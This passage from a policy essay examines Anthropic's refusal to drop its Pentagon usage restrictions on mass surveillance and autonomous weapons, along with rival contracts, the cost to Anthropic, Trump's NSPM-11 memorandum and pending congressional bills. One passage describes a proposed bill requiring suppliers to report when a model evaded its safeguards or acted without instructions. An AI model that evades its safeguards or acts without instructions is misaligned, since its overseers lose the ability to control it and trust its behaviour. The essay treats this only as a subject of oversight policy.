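Mythos made officials willing to listen to Anthropic, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon accepted either restriction to get the model. It didn't have to, because agencies wanted Mythos for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, which the restrictions had never prevented. A fairer test would be a model that the Pentagon badly wanted for a use Anthropic had prohibited, and so far there hasn't been one.

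### If a rival will sign, what does refusing change?

The most serious objection to Anthropic's stand is that the Pentagon could buy from a rival that accepts its terms, so a refusal would change the supplier but not how the military uses AI. By February 23, four days before Anthropic's deadline, xAI had agreed to put Grok on classified systems. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight companies signed up in May to provide AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use".

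A refusal can be valuable if it causes a delay that gives Congress time to act or engineers time to make the technology safer. Replacing Claude took months, but the Pentagon kept its copies while it looked for replacements, so its ordinary work continued. It is hard to say that Anthropic delayed the uses it banned, because neither was known to be under way.

The substitute may also be less capable, which matters more for weapons than for surveillance. Last year's model would probably be good enough to search a million people's files for critics of the government. But in the earlier example of 10,000 objects and 100 real targets, a system that is right 99 percent of the time flags 99 harmless objects, and one that is right 98 percent of the time flags 198. Anthropic's refusal would have kept a weapon out of service if reviewers rejected the worse system, but would have made the weapon more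 dangerous if they approved it.

The gap in quality between Anthropic's models and its rivals' may already have closed. An official said in February that the rivals were "just behind", and by September Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT.

The best counterargument is that Anthropic's position seems to have influenced its rivals' contracts. OpenAI amended its agreement on March 2 to cover commercially purchased data, a subject on which Anthropic's talks had broken down days before. OpenAI's users and employees could compare its terms with Anthropic's stricter ones, and they complained. Google's contract also mentions surveillance and autonomous weapons, though in weak terms. OpenAI might have asked for similar wording anyway, since Altman said he shared Anthropic's red lines, but the timing of the amendment suggests that the comparison influenced it.

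Anthropic may also have helped establish a public norm. OpenAI put mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons at the top of its own list of red lines, and senators have written bills about both. An official who wanted to cross one of those lines would now be under more pressure to justify it. But norms work by embarrassing people who break them, and the public rarely finds out what happens on a classified network. Google's 2018 pledge, a similar norm, lasted less than seven years.

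Some people would refuse even if refusing changed nothing, because they don't want to take part. An accountant can reasonably refuse to falsify the books even if the firm could hire someone who will. Not wanting to take part may be a good reason for Anthropic to refuse, but it doesn't limit what the military does.

### Why the companies did not hold out together

The Pentagon would have had much more trouble if every leading AI company had insisted on the same two restrictions. But it needs only one company to agree to work without them. Suppose four companies each have an independent 80 percent chance of holding out. The chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, and with eight companies it falls to about 17 percent.

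AI companies watch one another, so their decisions about military sales are not independent. A company might hold out longer if its rivals did, or it might see their refusal as a chance to win the business. Altman expected a competitor to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. A formal agreement among the companies not to sell might prevent this, but it could violate antitrust law.

Employees at OpenAI and Google tried to build a common front with an open letter in February, but their employers signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four industry groups told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had turned a dispute over commercial terms into a security finding. They said this had already led to canceled contracts and frozen partnerships, and warned that technology companies would "rationally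 recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk.

The groups were defending the rules of government contracting, and they took care to describe their members' own problems, such as having to rebuild products that contained Claude. Their warning soon looked rather unconvincing, because the Pentagon announced its eight new agreements nine days after they filed the brief.

Public opinion affected OpenAI more than the other companies did. OpenAI sells directly to consumers, who could delete ChatGPT and download Claude in a minute, and many did. Such pressure would work badly on a company like Palantir, which the public can't boycott, and even worse on the Pentagon. Downloads are also a poor measure of what Americans in general think, because most people who switched apps in protest already cared about the dispute.

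### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost little from the canceled contract itself, because the Pentagon had initially committed only about $2 million of the possible $200 million. But in evidence it gave Lin, the company estimated that the bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A $2 billion reduction would be about 14 percent of the $14 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic reported in February.

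That estimate assumed that every ban would stay in force, and Lin blocked most of them within a month. A company suing for relief also has a reason to emphasize the harm. The actual loss is probably well below the estimate, but Anthropic does not seem to have published a figure.

Some of the harm to Anthropic is harder to measure. Investors contacted the company with the same sorts of worries as its customers. 1789 Capital's reported decision not to invest may be another example, though Anthropic's older quarrels with the administration could explain it just as well.

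Anthropic also gained from the dispute. It won new users, and Amodei's stance was popular with his employees. The company went public in November 2026 even though the Pentagon's label was still in force. These gains don't prove that refusing was good for business, because Anthropic's annual revenue rate had nearly tripled in the six months before the ban, almost entirely from other customers, and might have grown just as fast if Amodei had signed.

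Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had customers besides the military. A startup that sold mostly to the military would have had to accept the terms or close.

Courts can make refusing less risky by stopping the government from punishing a company beyond ending its contract, as Lin did, but they can't make the Pentagon accept the company's limits. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. Reuters described the D.C. Circuit's September decision as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. If the decision stands, the next company to refuse will have to assume that the government may do more than end its contract.

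### Trump's memorandum on AI contractors

In June, while both lawsuits were undecided, Trump included instructions for dropping uncooperative AI suppliers in NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, as saying there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that this came from the Anthropic dispute.

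Trump told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable or degrade it. Agencies must also ensure that no company can significantly change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Michael described a similar fear in March, that a supplier might interfere with its model during an operation.

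Trump then ordered agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. Hegseth decides for military systems, the director of national intelligence for intelligence systems, and other agency heads for their own national security systems. They can end a contract "for default", meaning the company failed to do what it promised, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The order also covers subcontractors, so a company could not avoid it by selling through Palantir.

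Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to one year for urgent needs, such as military operations or testing. They must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense suggests that such a waiver could cover the NSA's use of Mythos. Such an exception lets the government keep using the best model without a long-term commitment to its maker.

The policies in the memorandum prohibit a *capability* to prevent use, but do not mention usage policies or "any lawful use". Once Anthropic had delivered Claude, it had no such capability, only a promise from its customer. Several summaries make the memorandum sound simpler than it is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and Crowell & Moring gives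 much the same account.

OpenAI's arrangement seems closer to what Trump prohibited, because OpenAI runs filters that it can update itself and that may block a request. The Pentagon could answer that it approved those filters when it signed the contract. But it isn't clear whether the government's approval excuses a company that can block use, or only one that changes a model. Officials will probably apply the memorandum to suppliers that annoy them. OpenAI hasn't done so yet, but if its filters ever do, officials could cite the memorandum to demand changes.

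The effect on suppliers will depend on what officials write into each contract. "I'm waiting to see what that looks like in a clause," Tillipman told Breaking Defense. Shanahan thought that if the administration lost in court, it could use the memorandum to try canceling Anthropic's contracts again. Tillipman thought Trump was preparing for future disputes with other companies, and did not read the memorandum as a "litigation hedge". The Pentagon's win in September has made a second attempt to cancel the contracts less necessary.

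The memorandum also bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The criticism is reasonable for purchased data, because a ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't cover surveillance that the law permits. A later president could also change the memorandum alone, as Trump did when he used NSPM-11 to cancel Biden's memorandum on the same subject.

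### Could Congress set the limits instead?

If a law set the limits, the Pentagon could not avoid them by switching to another company's model. Congress has mostly avoided setting such limits. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defense bill for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. The most notable ones required the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI and to create a standard way of assessing its models. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that Congress had not legislated on how the Pentagon uses AI models or on how reliable they must be.

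The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would go further. Liang reports that it would require weapons with AI to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets. The draft would make the existing senior reviews a legal requirement, create a database of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

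Some of this language came from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision as keeping people in charge of lethal force. But the language was less strict than Anthropic's restriction. A commander can be responsible for an attack without having chosen the target. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so a drone that finds and attacks people by itself would still be legal if it passed its reviews.

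The draft also depends on good testing. It gives much of that work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

Another Senate bill, S. 4656, counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator supervises it. Its definition of an AI contract includes hosting a model or building it into another product. Rules based on that definition would cover arrangements like Palantir's, which a law about model developers alone might miss.

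Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, have proposed a bill to regulate the suppliers. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their models' training, and report within 72 hours serious incidents such as the theft of a model. They would also have to tell the Pentagon when a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions.

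The bill would address the fear of a secretly altered model more sensibly than the supply-chain label did, because it would apply to every large supplier and give the Pentagon evidence about the risk before it had to decide whether to exclude any of them. It would not restrict what the Pentagon does with AI.

| Measure | Whom it restrains | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | AI suppliers and the agencies that hire them | Signed June 5 |
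| Senate defense bill, S. 4784 | The Pentagon | Committee finished its draft on June 10; a 50–46 vote failed to bring it to the floor |
| House defense bill, H.R. 8800 | The Pentagon, with less specific AI rules | Passed the House on July 22 |
| Banks and Gillibrand's bill | Large AI suppliers | Proposed by October 8 |

The House vote was 216 to 212, according to POGO, a group that monitors government spending, and *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). POGO links to the official roll call, so its count is more reliable than the 219 to 206 that MeriTalk reported. Lee explains that Democrats in both chambers opposed the bills mainly because of the war with Iran, so the AI rules stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI.

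House and Senate negotiators can still combine the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the final package could appear within days. Public reports had not yet shown which of the AI rules, if any, it would include.

Even if Congress passes limits, it will have trouble checking whether the Pentagon follows them. On November 20 Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. They must also withhold from Congress any communications over which the White House or the agency claims executive privilege. A senator could still ask an AI company what it had agreed to let the Pentagon do, but the White House would hear about the question and might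 be able to block part of the answer.
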